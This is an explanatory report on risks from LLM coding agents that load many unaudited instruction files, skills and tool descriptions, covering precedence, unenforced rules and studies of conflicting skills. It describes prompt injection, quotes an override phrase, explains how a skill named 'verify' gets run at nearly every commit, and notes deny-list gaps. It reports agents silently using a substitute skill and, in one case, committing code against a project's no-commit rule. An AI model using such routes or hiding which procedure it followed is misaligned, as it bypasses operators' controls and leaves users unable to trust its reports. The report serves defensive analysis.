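# Risks to organisations from LLM agents that run on many unaudited instruction files and skills

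## What an enterprise agent reads before it acts

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop, so that the model can read files, call tools and take actions as well as write replies. Companies use LLM agents to write and test code, answer customers and process documents. How an agent behaves depends partly on the model and partly on the text it reads, including standing rules, procedures for particular jobs, descriptions of tools and notes from earlier sessions. Employees write some of this text. The rest comes from the agent's vendor, software suppliers and strangers who publish files on the internet, so a company can easily end up with an agent whose full instructions no employee has read.

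Several kinds of failure depend on what reaches the model and how it gets there. A file may contain a rule that nothing enforces. Two procedures for the same job may contradict each other, or a procedure may describe a system that the company has since replaced. Somebody may install a procedure that an attacker wrote, or one that was harmless when it was reviewed but changed afterwards. Files that are each acceptable can also cause damage when combined.

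### The agent, the harness and the input context

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software around it, the harness, supplies the rest. One round of work goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the input and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies, either with an answer or with a request for a tool call. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, defines a tool call as any action the agent takes through a tool, such as writing a file, running a shell command or querying an external service.
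3. The harness runs the tool call, if its settings permit it, and adds the result to the input.
4. The harness sends the enlarged input back to the model, and the loop continues until the model replies without asking for a tool.

The input context is everything the model receives at one of these steps, whoever wrote it. The model has only this context and its training to work from, so a company policy has no effect on it unless the harness loads that policy. If the harness also loads a downloaded file, any stray paragraph in that file becomes part of the same input as the policy.

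Developers measure the input context in tokens, fragments of text that average about four characters in English. Each model has an upper limit, called its context window. Anthropic says this can be as large as 1 million tokens for many of its newer Claude models.

### How the harness assembles the input

Anthropic documents in detail what Claude Code, its coding agent, reads before it acts. Other coding agents work similarly. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *One Skill Too Many* that Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot also load skills from project and personal folders, though they differ in the details. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a sample session, with representative token counts, in which a developer asks Claude Code to fix a login bug.

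The agent first reads the system prompt, which holds the core instructions on behaviour, tool use and the format of replies. Anthropic writes this prompt, although a customer can append text at launch. In the sample session it takes up 4,200 tokens, and the developer never sees it. That count is probably too high for current models, since Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models.

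The company that deploys the agent can then add managed settings and a managed instruction file, which are easy to confuse. Managed settings configure the harness. An administrator can use them to block a command or a file path, and the harness applies them regardless of the model's output. A managed instruction file is prose for the model. An administrator distributes it to every machine (on Linux it sits at `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md`), and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends it for code style, data handling, compliance reminders and similar matters. Only the settings are binding on the agent, which is important when instructions conflict.

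The harness loads other instruction files next. A developer can keep personal preferences in a CLAUDE.md file in the home directory, which the harness loads in every project on that machine. The team keeps a project CLAUDE.md in the repository, the shared store of the code and its history, so everyone who works on the code gets the same file. A CLAUDE.local.md file holds one developer's private notes on one project. The harness looks for project and local files in the working directory and every directory above it, and joins them into one text. According to Anthropic's support site, it gives the model this text as a user message immediately after the system prompt. Instruction files can import other files, which can import others, up to four steps deep. The harness loads files in subdirectories later, when the agent starts to work there. Rules that a team has tied to certain types of file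 also load later.

The files on disk do not always show what the model received. The harness strips some comments out of CLAUDE.md before loading it, so a note that a maintainer left in one for colleagues does not reach the model by that route. Many repositories use AGENTS.md because several vendors' agents recognise it, but Claude Code by default reads it only when it finds no project CLAUDE.md and no CLAUDE.local.md. Anthropic warns that a developer who creates a private CLAUDE.local.md in such a repository therefore switches off the team's AGENTS.md in their own sessions. Colleagues do not notice, because their agents still read the file.

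An agent also reads descriptions of its tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that several vendors share. It typically connects the agent to a system such as a database or a ticketing system. Whoever writes the server also writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. By default, Claude Code loads only the tool names at the start, which takes up 120 tokens in the sample session, and fetches a full description when a task seems to need that tool. A company can also set it to load every description at once.

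The agent also writes some of its own input. Claude Code's automatic memory, which is on by default in local sessions, holds the model's notes on the developer's role, corrections it has received, ongoing work and where to find things. At the start of every session, the harness loads the index of these notes, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The notes stay on one machine, so two developers on the same project can have agents with quite different notes, possibly without either developer having opened them.

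The sample session contains about 7,850 tokens before the developer types anything, including a listing of skills (450 tokens) and some facts about the machine (280). The developer's request is 45 tokens long, a little over half a per cent of the total. If the system prompt were 80% shorter and everything else stayed the same, the request would still be only about 1% of the total.

The agent then reads text from other authors as it works. To fix the bug, it reads four files totalling 6,900 tokens, and the terminal shows the developer a single line for each. Search results and test output enter the input context the same way. In a company, the agent might also read a customer's email or a supplier's web page, so someone with no access to the company's systems can write text that ends up in the context. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text placed there to make the agent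 act against the wishes of its user or operator.

In a long session, the agent may also hand part of the job to a subagent, a second run of a model with its own input context. The harness gives the subagent its own system prompt and, in most cases, the same project file, skills and servers, but the main agent's model writes the assignment. When the input approaches the size limit, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction. The model then no longer has the exact wording of what it read in that part.

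### How a skill loads

A skill is a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md, which has a short header, usually a name and a description, followed by instructions for one kind of task. The folder may also hold reference documents and scripts. Teams write skills for things a capable model would not do unprompted, such as following a house format for code changes, a release checklist or a safety rule. Anthropic introduced the format and then published it as an open specification, so a skill written for one vendor's agent can usually run in another's.

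Skills load in two stages. At the start of a session, the harness lists the names and descriptions of the available skills, which takes roughly 100 tokens per skill according to Destefanis. The model compares this list with the request and selects any skill that seems to fit. The body of SKILL.md enters the input context only after this selection, and it remains there for later turns. Reference documents load only when the body points to them and the task needs them. Scripts normally run without their source code entering the input, so the model receives only their output.

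Because unused skills take up little context, a project can hold many of them, but the model has to choose among them based on very little text. Yan and colleagues point out that a skill's requirements are usually in its body, which the model reads only after choosing the skill. Destefanis describes the choice as probabilistic, with no compiler or type system to confirm that the right skill ran. A user can avoid this uncertainty by typing the skill's name. A skill's author can also make this the only way to invoke it, in which case the harness leaves its description out of the list the model chooses from.

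A SKILL.md file can contain shell commands and grant permissions as well as give instructions. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a notation for including a shell command as a line in the body. The harness runs the command and replaces the line with its output before the model sees the skill; the page's example inserts all the uncommitted changes in the repository. The header can grant permissions, for instance by listing tools that the agent may use without asking during that turn. A reviewer who reads a skill only as instructions will miss both the commands and the permissions.

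Two limits determine how much of each skill the model receives in the first stage. Claude Code cuts each skill's description at 1,536 characters, counting an optional field on when to use the skill but not the skill's name. It also limits the whole listing to 1% of the model's context window. Yan and colleagues measured this limit at 6,000 characters with Opus 5, and at 8,000 with either Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6. When the listing exceeds this limit, Claude Code keeps every name and drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least.

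Even a small collection of skills can overflow the budget. Yan and colleagues built test projects with two skills in addition to those that ship with Claude Code, and found that under the default budget 95.8% of the listings for Opus 5 would have lost at least one of the two descriptions. They raised the budget to 20,000 characters for their experiments. Their test machines started fresh for every run, so the harness presumably had no record of which skills had been used. A regular user's favourite skills should be more likely to keep their descriptions.

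### Who can install a skill, and how skills pile up

Yan and colleagues distinguish five places where a skill for Claude Code can sit. Control over them is spread widely.

| Place | Who controls it | Which sessions load it |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (managed settings directory) | The administrators of the company's machines | Those of all users on machines where the company deploys it |
| Personal (a folder in the home directory) | The individual developer | All of that developer's projects on the machine |
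| Project (`.claude/skills/` in the repository) | Anyone who can get a change accepted into the repository | Sessions in that repository |
| Nested (the same folder inside a subdirectory) | Usually the team that looks after the subdirectory | Sessions that start there, and others once the agent works on files there |
| Plugin (an installable bundle of skills, tools and settings) | The publisher writes it; a user or the repository's settings switch it on | Sessions in which the plugin is on |

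Anthropic now lists two more sources of skills. A developer can add a folder from outside the project when starting a session, and the harness can download skills from the developer's claude.ai account, including ones that the employer or Anthropic provides there. Claude Code also ships with its own skills.

Skills reach an agent by several routes, none of which requires anyone to check how many there are in total. When a team commits a few skills to its repository, every colleague who works there receives them. Developers also bring their personal skills from project to project. A plugin may include several skills when the person who installed it wanted only one. Some teams copy an entire published collection into their repository. Yan and colleagues found 489 projects that had done so, with up to 1,382 skills in a project. The agent can also add skills itself. Claude Code has a built-in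 skill for checking that an application runs, and when Claude Code has to work out the steps itself, it can save them in the repository as a new project skill. With this many sources, an agent often has more than one skill for the same job.

Counts of public skills give an idea of the scale, although they do not all measure the same thing. Yan and colleagues cite one earlier study that collected 138,133 SKILL.md files from 20,556 repositories, and another that collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, or registries, which are public sites where users find and install skills or plugins. Their own starting corpus, from 18 July 2026, contains 105,302 copies of 55,698 distinct skills in 20,947 repositories. The lower count does not indicate a decline, because the corpus leaves out copies in forks (duplicates of whole repositories) and relies mainly on a code search that returns at most 1,000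 results per query. When the researchers fetched the complete file list of each repository, they found 219,817 distinct SKILL.md files in skill directories alone.

Agents may never load some published skills. To get closer to actual use, Yan and colleagues reconstructed what Claude Code would load in real projects and in repositories where developers keep their personal configuration. Of the 5,106 lists of installed skills they obtained, 4,342 (85%) held at least two distinct skills. The lists are probably too short, because public repositories rarely include the plugins and personal skills that each developer adds. The lists also exclude private repositories, where most companies keep their code, so the number of skills a typical company agent has installed is still a guess.

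### An invented example: the payments firm

Suppose a payments firm runs a coding agent on the repository that holds its refund and settlement code. The agent loads text the way Claude Code does. Its sources are a vendor's system prompt, a company policy, two instruction files, 40 skills and the tools of three MCP servers.

The 40 skills come from four sources. The payments team wrote 12 of them. Another 18 came in a public collection that an engineer copied into the repository to get one skill on database migrations. Six belong to a plugin that the repository's settings turn on for everybody, and four are in the personal folder of the developer running the session. Of the three servers, the firm's platform team built the one that reaches the test ledger, the supplier of the ticketing system runs another, and the third is an open-source program for querying databases.

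| Layer | Who wrote it | Who at the firm has read it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor | Nobody |
| Company policy (managed instruction file) | The security team | The security team, the compliance officer and a few developers |
| Project instruction file | About a dozen engineers over two years, two of whom have left | Most of the team in part; nobody recently from start to finish |
| Personal instruction file | The developer | The developer |
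| 12 team skills | The payments team | The author and one reviewer of each |
| 18 skills from the public collection | Strangers, several of them anonymous | One engineer, who read one skill |
| 6 plugin skills | The plugin's publisher | Nobody; the engineer who enabled the plugin read its summary page |
| 4 personal skills | The developer, who adapted two from a blog | The developer |
| Tool descriptions from three MCP servers | The platform team, the ticketing supplier, open-source volunteers | The platform team has read its own |
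| Memories | The model, during earlier sessions | Perhaps the developer |
| The request | The developer | The developer |
| Tool output | Colleagues, suppliers, and customers who file tickets | Nobody before the model does |

The security team could truthfully report that it has reviewed the policy, and the payments team could truthfully report that it reviews its own skills. But neither statement covers the 24 skills from the collection and the plugin, which make up more than half of the list.

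The descriptions of the 40 skills can total at most 40 × 1,536 = 61,440 characters, or around 15,000 tokens, plus the names. The model would receive that much only if the firm had raised the budget for the skill listing. Under the defaults that Yan and colleagues measured, the whole listing has to fit in 6,000 to 8,000 characters. That leaves 150 to 200 characters per skill, including its name, and less once the vendor's own skills are included. If every description were the maximum length, the model would see about a tenth of the text, or slightly more.

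The harness would drop the descriptions of rarely used skills first. These would include the team's skill that explains how to report a data breach to the regulator, so during a breach the model would have to recognise that skill by its name alone. Because developers use different skills, two people with identical files could have agents that receive different descriptions.

Reading the skills in full is a larger job. Anthropic advises authors to keep SKILL.md under 500 lines. If all 40 files came close to that length, a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 lines of instructions, not counting the scripts and reference documents in the same folders.

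## Which instruction prevails, and which rules are enforced

Even an employee who had read every file on the payments firm's list could not predict from the text alone what the agent would do. Suppose the company policy forbids pushing code straight to the main branch, but the project instruction file tells the agent to push urgent fixes there. Both instructions are in ordinary English, and nothing in either one determines which prevails.

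When two instructions conflict, the harness might apply a fixed order and show the model only one of them. If the model receives both, the outcome depends on how its developer trained it to rank its inputs. Both cases concern precedence, the order that decides which of two conflicting instructions prevails. Enforcement concerns whether anything stops the agent from breaking a rule, even one that nothing contradicts. An administrator may have set a built-in control, a harness setting that blocks or permits an action whatever the model decides. If that control blocks the push, the harness refuses it even if the model attempts it.

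### Two skills with the same name

Harnesses apply a fixed order of precedence mainly to skills. For example, a payments team may keep a skill called `refund-check` in the repository while a developer has a different skill with the same name in a personal folder. For this case, Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Google's *Managing Agent Skills* and GitHub's reference page for its Copilot CLI describe three different outcomes between them.

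| Agent | Which `refund-check` the agent uses | Related rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | The personal one | An enterprise skill overrides both; a plugin's skill stays available under a longer name |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Either: both can appear in the list | Codex does not merge skills that share a name |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | The project's | Personal and project skills both override those from extensions and those built in |
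| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | The project's | Project-level MCP servers and custom agents also override personal ones of the same name |

As Yan and colleagues point out, the implementation guide for the skill format calls the project-first rule the universal convention. Anthropic introduced the format, but its own agent does the opposite.

Putting project skills first gives everyone on a team the same procedure, but it also lets anyone who can get a change accepted into the repository override a developer's own skill. Putting personal skills first prevents that, but a developer can then override the team's skill without noticing. Yan and colleagues cite a public report in which a developer asked for a project's self-improvement skill, but a personal copy with the same name ran instead and began working on an unrelated repository. The developer found out only by reading the output.

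A company that uses several agents has to deal with several orders of precedence. Codex and Gemini CLI can load skills from the same folders, since both look in `.agents/skills/` in the project and in the home directory. A developer who switches between them can therefore get a different refund procedure without changing a file, and testing a skill in one agent doesn't show that it works in the others. Gemini CLI must ask permission each time it activates a skill, which gives the user a chance to notice the wrong one.

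The simplest remedy is to give the skill a name that nobody else is likely to choose, such as `acme-payments-refund-check`, because the order of precedence matters only when names clash. In Claude Code, an administrator can also install the skill at the enterprise level, where it overrides others with the same name. Codex has a folder for administrators too, but by OpenAI's description a skill placed there would appear beside others with the same name without replacing them. Google's list of places for skills has no administrator level.

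In Claude Code, a project skill called `code-review` replaces the vendor's command of that name, although the vendor's alias `/review` never runs the replacement. If a project skill called `verify` or `simplify` exists when a session starts, Claude Code normally instructs the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. Someone who adds a skill folder with either of these two names to the repository can therefore get its contents used at nearly every commit, so a reviewer should check a skill's name as well as its contents.

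Even a fixed order of precedence does not stop a model from reading overridden instructions. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, models read the files of an overridden skill in 29.2% of runs. The harness had left the skill out of the listing, but its files were still on disk, where the agent could open them.

### When the model receives both instructions

Claude Code treats instruction files differently from skills. It gives the model every instruction file, and according to Anthropic none overrides another. The organisation's managed file comes first, then the developer's personal file, then the project files, ordered from the top of the directory tree down to the working directory. Anthropic says project rules have higher priority than personal ones because they load later, but it also warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules.

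Individual developers at the payments firm cannot exclude the managed policy file, so every session's input will include the ban on pushing to the main branch. But nothing in the harness makes the ban prevail over a project file that comes later in the input.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two agents present instruction files to the model. Claude Code introduces them by saying that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that the model must follow them exactly. Codex CLI puts AGENTS.md under a heading with the project's path and inside a tag that labels it as instructions, without the emphatic wording. Both send the personal file and the project file in a single user message, with the personal file first. The model receives the project's code only later, as a tool result, when the agent opens a file.

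According to Anthropic's support site, Claude Code does not reread CLAUDE.md on each turn. If the security team distributes an urgent rule at noon, a session that began in the morning keeps using the old text until the harness compacts the conversation, the developer opens the file with `/memory`, or a new session starts.

How a model weighs these inputs depends on a ranking called the instruction hierarchy, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2024 as a defence against prompt injection. A model that treated all text alike might obey a web page containing the sentence "ignore your previous instructions". Developers therefore train models to follow system and user messages ahead of text that tools return. Xu and Wu note that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. They also note that a training dataset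 released in 2026 strengthens the same ranking.

The hierarchy ranks text by the channel it arrives through, which is a poor guide to who wrote it. If an engineer copies a stranger's repository, the repository's instruction file enters the input in the same message as the firm's own policy. If the agent opens a memo from the compliance officer while working, the memo enters as tool output and ranks below the stranger's file.

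The hierarchy also does not settle a conflict between two texts of the same rank, such as the firm's policy and its project file. Explicit wording may help. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the personal file giving existing code precedence over documentation, the agents mostly disregarded the project file's outdated conventions, even though that file came later in the message. The payments firm could similarly state in its policy that the policy prevails over project files and that the agent should report any contradiction. The firm would have to test this wording, since Xu and Wu did not test a sentence of that kind.

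A recent experiment by Xu and Wu indicates how reliably agents keep to the ranking. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, and 90.1% of the agents' choices followed a written convention that the existing code contradicted. That rate is high, but the rules were about matters such as whether to use print or logging, and nobody was trying to make the agents break them. Xu and Wu also cite work in which agents acted on tool output when no instruction covered the matter, for example by carrying out steps suggested in an error message. The ranking offers less protection in such cases, because no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with the injected text.

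### Rules that the harness can enforce

A built-in control takes effect after the model requests a tool call and before the harness runs it. If the model requests `npm publish`, which releases a JavaScript package to the public, the harness compares the request with the patterns in its settings. It refuses if a deny rule matches, and waits for the user's approval if an ask rule matches. Claude Code can also run shell commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses they can reach. These controls apply regardless of the model's reasons for the request.

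*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Ting Yan, 2026) examines how many of the security rules in public CLAUDE.md files could be enforced this way. Yan ran a GitHub code search on 14 August 2026, examined 647 repositories and kept 481, leaving out forks, very short files and files not mainly in English. A script split each file into lines or sentences and kept those with a rule word such as "must", "never" or "do not", producing 4,661 candidate segments.

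Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled each segment by whether breaking the rule could cause a security or privacy harm and, if so, whether Claude Code has a documented built-in control that can apply the same rule without extra code. It labelled 870 segments as security-related and 144 of those as having a matching control.

A control counted as a match only if it covered the agent's action and its target, the circumstances in which the action is wrong, and whose approval it needs. A control did not count if it could apply the rule only by also blocking many safe actions. These examples come from the files and from Yan's discussion of them.

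| Rule | Matching control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes | A deny rule can block that exact command |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | No | No built-in control reads the content of a commit |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | An ask rule makes the harness wait for approval |
| Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | No | A pattern cannot tell a release from any other occasion |
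| Delete the team only after all members have shut down | No | The harness cannot see whether they have shut down |

The ban on running `rails credentials` and the ban on committing secrets protect the same kind of information, and a developer could easily write them on adjacent lines. The harness can enforce the first by matching a fixed string, but enforcing the second requires a check that reads the files and recognises secrets such as passwords.

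Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 segments without seeing the model's answers. They agreed on the control for 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related. The model had counted too many matches, partly because its prompt told it to include uncertain cases. Yan reports the result under three standards.

| Standard for a match | Rules with a matching control | 95% confidence interval |
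|---|---|---|
| The model's answers on all 870 segments | 16.6% | 12.5–21.4% |
| One practitioner, loose: a control can target the rule's command, path or domain | 14.3% | 7.6–23.4% |
| Both practitioners, strict: the control covers the whole rule | 4.4% | 2.6–6.7% |

Yan treats 4.4% as the main estimate and gives a range of about 4–16%. The top and bottom rows differ for two reasons. Under the strict standard, only 35% of the model's 144 matches count, or about 50. The practitioners also recognised security rules that the model had missed, and Yan's error rates imply a total of roughly 1,160 rather than 870. Fifty out of 1,160 is a little over 4%.

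The script also missed some rules. A practitioner who read 50 of the files in full found 95 security rules, and the script had caught 63 of them (66.3%, 95% confidence interval 48.8–82.0%). The rules it missed were mostly flat statements, rules split across headings, or rules in words that the script did not search for. Nobody has checked whether these rules have matching controls as often as the rules it caught.

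The files may also differ from those inside companies. Most of the security-related segments come from repositories created in 2025 or 2026, and 58% of the repositories have no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. When Yan ran the same procedure on an independent collection of CLAUDE.md files, the model's figure rose to 25.1%. No human checked those labels, and because the model overcounted in the main sample, a strict count would probably be much lower.

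Whether a rule has a control seems to depend on what the rule covers. The model found controls for 31.5% of the rules on destructive commands, but for only 6.9% of those on authorisation and approval and 5.6% of those on personal data. This gap would be a serious concern for a payments firm if it held up, but the evidence is weak because the model and a practitioner put a rule in the same category only 57.1% of the time. The model found controls for 23% of rules with "never" and 19% of rules with "do not", with overlapping margins of error, so a rule's wording doesn't help predict whether it has a control.

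All of these figures concern whether Claude Code's documentation describes a suitable control. Yan did not measure whether a repository had switched the control on, whether it works when the agent runs, or whether the model follows the written rule anyway. A rule with a matching control may therefore be unprotected if nobody configured it. The study also did not look for enforcement outside the file, such as a company's own scripts or the automated checks that run when someone submits code, so a rule without a matching control may still be well protected.

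### Is an unenforced rule worthless?

Despite these figures, rules that a security team cannot enforce are still worth writing, because models act on plain text much of the time. Yan cites a 2026 review by M. Rashidi in which removing a single unenforced sentence that declared the scope of a task raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

Whether obeying a rule "much of the time" is good enough depends on how much harm one failure does. If a model obeys a rule 99% of the time and each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 occasions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A colleague will correct the occasional misnamed file, but putting production passwords in a public repository even once may do serious harm. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause a breach. Yan cites security research in which malicious text overrode a model's instructions,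 but the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and do not give a failure rate for current models.

Built-in controls also fail. The same review by Rashidi, as Yan reports it, rates the lists of forbidden commands that come with such products as 69.0–98.6% fragile. To enforce the ban on pushing to the main branch, an administrator might block any push command that contains the word "main", but a plain `git push` can have the same effect when the agent is already working on that branch. Blocking every push would close the gap but also stop legitimate work. The firm would do better to have the server that hosts the code refuse pushes to main, whoever makes them.

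Companies can add their own enforcement with hooks. A hook is usually a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call, and it can block the call. Anthropic recommends hooks for anything that must happen at a particular moment, since they run regardless of what the model decides. Yan and colleagues used a hook to block a model's first attempt to open the wrong one of two similar skills, and the model switched to the intended skill in 96% of cases. To enforce the ban on committing secrets, a company could install a scanner that searches each commit, whether by an employee or an agent, for text resembling a key or password.

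Ting Yan left hooks out of the count because somebody has to write the code or connect another tool. Yan excluded hooks that pass the decision to a model because they bring back the dependence on a model's judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 roughly sorted the 870 rules and put 446 in the group that added code could check, 181 in the group that needs open-ended judgement, and 99 in the group that depends on information the harness does not have. It labelled the other 144 as having a matching control. Nobody verified this sorting, and Yan warns against treating the 446 as the share of the problem that code could solve. The sorting does suggest that some rules will remain text for the model to interpret. For example, a scanner can look for card numbers in a log, but not for every combination of details that would identify a customer.

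Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only" channel because a developer who adds a security rule gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it. Yan proposes that agents show beside each rule whether it is enforced. Until they do, someone has to compare the rules with the documentation on controls, which is easy to get wrong. Yan's own reference table listed a setting that grants access to extra directories as one that restricts access. It was also imprecise about the network sandbox, where a list of allowed domains blocks nothing unless the administrator turns on a second, stricter setting. Neither mistake changed the study's results, but an administrator who made the sandbox mistake would have an agent that can still connect to any site.

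## When well-meant skills conflict

The payments firm has 12 skills from its own team and 18 from a public collection, and both sets could easily include a skill for preparing a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review. The team's version might require a line naming the person who approved any change to refunds, while the collection's version might require only a short summary. If the two skills have different names, no order of precedence applies and the model chooses between them, so the approver's name might be left out.

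Yan and colleagues define a conflict from the point of view of a user who installed one skill for a purpose. Two skills conflict if installing both changes what that user gets, compared with installing the chosen skill alone. In substitution, the agent uses the other skill instead. In interference, the agent uses the right skill but the result still changes, for example because the agent has also read the other skill and followed some of its instructions. (Skills for different jobs can also cause harm together, which is a separate problem.)

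Someone who checks only whether the agent completed the task will see neither form. Both of the firm's skills produce a usable pull request, so a test for that passes whichever skill the agent uses. Most benchmarks for skills also check only task completion. Yan and colleagues cite SWE-Skills-Bench, in which 39 of 49 skills made no difference to the pass rate, so losing one of those 39 could not lower it.

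They therefore measured only core functions, their term for requirements in a skill that a competent model would not meet without that skill and that someone can check in the output. Fidelity is the share of these requirements that a run fulfils. A core function is exclusive if the similar skill does not require it, as with the approver's name. In the pairs they tested, 73% of the applicable core functions were exclusive.

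One of their cases involved a project skill called `checkpoint`, which forbids any change to the state of git, the program that records versions of the code. With only this skill installed, Haiku 4.5 saved a handoff note and committed nothing. The researchers then added a similar skill with the same name, in a folder called `checkpoint-2`. Given the same request, the model used the new skill, committed the work, and did not say which skill it had used. Both runs completed the task, but the second broke the rule that the project had installed the original skill to enforce.

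### What happened in 312 pairs of real skills

Yan and colleagues searched public skills from 20,947 repositories to find out how common such pairs are, and collected 822,109 pairs with similar descriptions. They had GPT-6 Astra check a random sample of 3,754 pairs, and it judged that 1,639 did the same job. They estimate from these results that 23.5% of installed skills sit beside another skill for the same job. The share was 37% in projects that had copied a whole collection and 19% elsewhere. These figures are probably too low, because the model checked only the most similar candidate for each skill. In more than half of the pairs found within a project, the installed skill contained conventions rather than specialist knowledge, and losing a skill of that kind does not affect task completion.

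They then ran 312 pairs in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5. Each pair had one request, which called for the installed skill's task without naming the skill. The agent received this request with the installed skill alone, with the similar skill alone, with both, and with the installed skill plus an unrelated one. Further runs varied the listing order, the installation location and other details, bringing the total to 6,368 runs. The table compares runs with both skills to runs with only the installed one.

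| Measure | Change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that use the installed skill | −19.9 | −23.1 to −16.7 |
| Tasks completed | +1.9 | −1.0 to +4.9 |
| Fidelity, first three core functions | −2.6 | −4.4 to −0.8 |
| Fidelity, exclusive core functions | −5.6 | −7.3 to −3.8 |
| Fidelity, shared core functions | +0.1 | −2.8 to +2.9 |

Adding an unrelated skill lowered the use of the installed skill by only 5.9 points and left fidelity essentially unchanged. The loss therefore comes mainly from the similarity of the two skills rather than from having one more skill in the list.

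Substitution was more common than interference. With both skills present, the agent used only the similar skill in 12.1% of runs and neither skill in 38.0%. Runs that used neither skill accounted for 45% of the lost fidelity, and runs that used only the similar skill accounted for 36%. Runs that used the installed skill, where interference would appear, accounted for only 20%.

Users would rarely have noticed the replacement. In the 113 runs where the similar skill replaced the installed one, the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only one (0.9%). None of these replies mentioned a second suitable skill or asked the user to choose.

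Reversing the order of the two skills in the listing hardly mattered, but where the similar skill was installed did. When the two skills had the same name, the agent used the similar skill in only 2.9% of runs if it came from a plugin. When the similar skill was in the developer's personal folder, where Claude Code lets it override the project's skill, use of the installed skill fell by 35 percentage points.

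The results do not seem specific to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. The researchers repeated the main comparison on 193 of the pairs in Codex, using three OpenAI models. Use of the installed skill fell by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 in Claude Code on the same pairs. Fidelity on the first three exclusive core functions fell by 3.4 points in Codex and 4.6 in Claude Code. Task completion did not fall in Codex either.

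Much of the measurement depends on GPT-6 Astra, which confirmed the pairs, extracted the core functions and judged most of the outputs. Two of the researchers checked samples of each step, and their agreement with the model ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 (1 is perfect). That is high enough for tentative conclusions and, in some steps, firm ones. The loss was also larger on requirements that a script could check (4.2 points) than on those the model judged (1.2), so bias in the model's judgements is unlikely to explain it.

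### When the model has read both skills

In these runs the agent often opened only one of the two files. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) prevented this by placing both files in the system prompt, with an instruction to follow every rule of every loaded skill. They wrote 16 pairs of skills for short texts such as commit messages, bug reports and database queries. Each skill had one worked example and six rules that a program could check.

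The two skills in each pair contradicted each other on only one rule. They shared a second rule, and a third could be combined with its counterpart if the model arranged the text carefully. Each skill's other three rules appeared only in that skill and were compatible with the other skill. In the commit-message pair, one skill required the subject line to start with a label such as "feat:", and the other required it to start with the ticket number. The label skill also required lines on the reason for the change and its risk. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, followed the ticket-first skill in full and left out both lines, although it could have included them.

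Seven models followed 93–99% of a skill's rules when they had that skill alone, but 61–62% when they also had a second skill that contradicted it. The contradiction explains little of this drop, because compliance still fell by 28–35 points on the five rules in each skill that were compatible with the other skill. In 45–78% of outputs, depending on the model, the model followed all three of one skill's conflicting rules and none of the other's. Which skill the model followed often depended on the order in which they were loaded. In these outputs, GPT-4.1 favoured the skill listed first 77% of the time, but Phi-4-mini did so only 3% of the time.

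The worked examples caused most of the takeovers. Each example showed a text that followed only one skill, and the models tended to copy that format. When only one of the two skills kept its example, that skill accounted for 67–93% of takeovers on five of the six models tested. When both files ended with the same example, written to follow both skills, takeovers fell to 1–15% of outputs.

Razmara and colleagues then compared several remedies. Because of the contradiction and the shared rule, an output can follow at most ten distinct rules, and one that follows only the preferred skill scores 60%.

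| Remedy | Achievable rules followed, five small models | Achievable rules followed, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1 | Fully correct outputs, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58–60% | 59–60% | 1% |
| State which skill has priority | 62–65% | 63–71% | 0–9% |
| Tell the model to apply both skills | 69–78% | 88–89% | 21–22% |
| One merged file by Claude Opus 5.5 | 96–99% | 99% | 91–94% |

The models were instructed to apply both skills and told which one to follow where two rules contradicted each other. Even so, the two larger models followed the preferred skill's rule in only 59% and 73% of outputs.

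Claude Opus 5.5 produced the merged file by listing the rules of both skills, labelling the pairs that interact, writing one combined rule for each pair that needed careful arrangement, and adding a worked example that followed all the rules. The quality of the merge depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 48 interacting pairs correctly, while GPT-4.1 labelled 39 correctly and Phi-4-mini two. A correct example raised the share of rules followed by 12–17 points, but an incorrect one raised it little or not at all. Real skills do not come with programs that check the example, so a company that merges skills should have somebody check it against every rule.

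These percentages are probably too high for a company's coding agent. The researchers constructed the skills, the models only had to write a short text, and none of the seven models was a leading one in late 2026. When the researchers reanalysed the public results of Yan and colleagues, runs in which Claude Code had used both skills met the installed skill's exclusive requirements about 8 percentage points less often than the paired runs with that skill alone. The agent chose when to use both skills, so the difference may have other causes. The problem could still affect strong models in practice, since Opus 5 used both skills in 36.8% of runs where a similar skill was present.

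### Larger libraries and longer lists of rules

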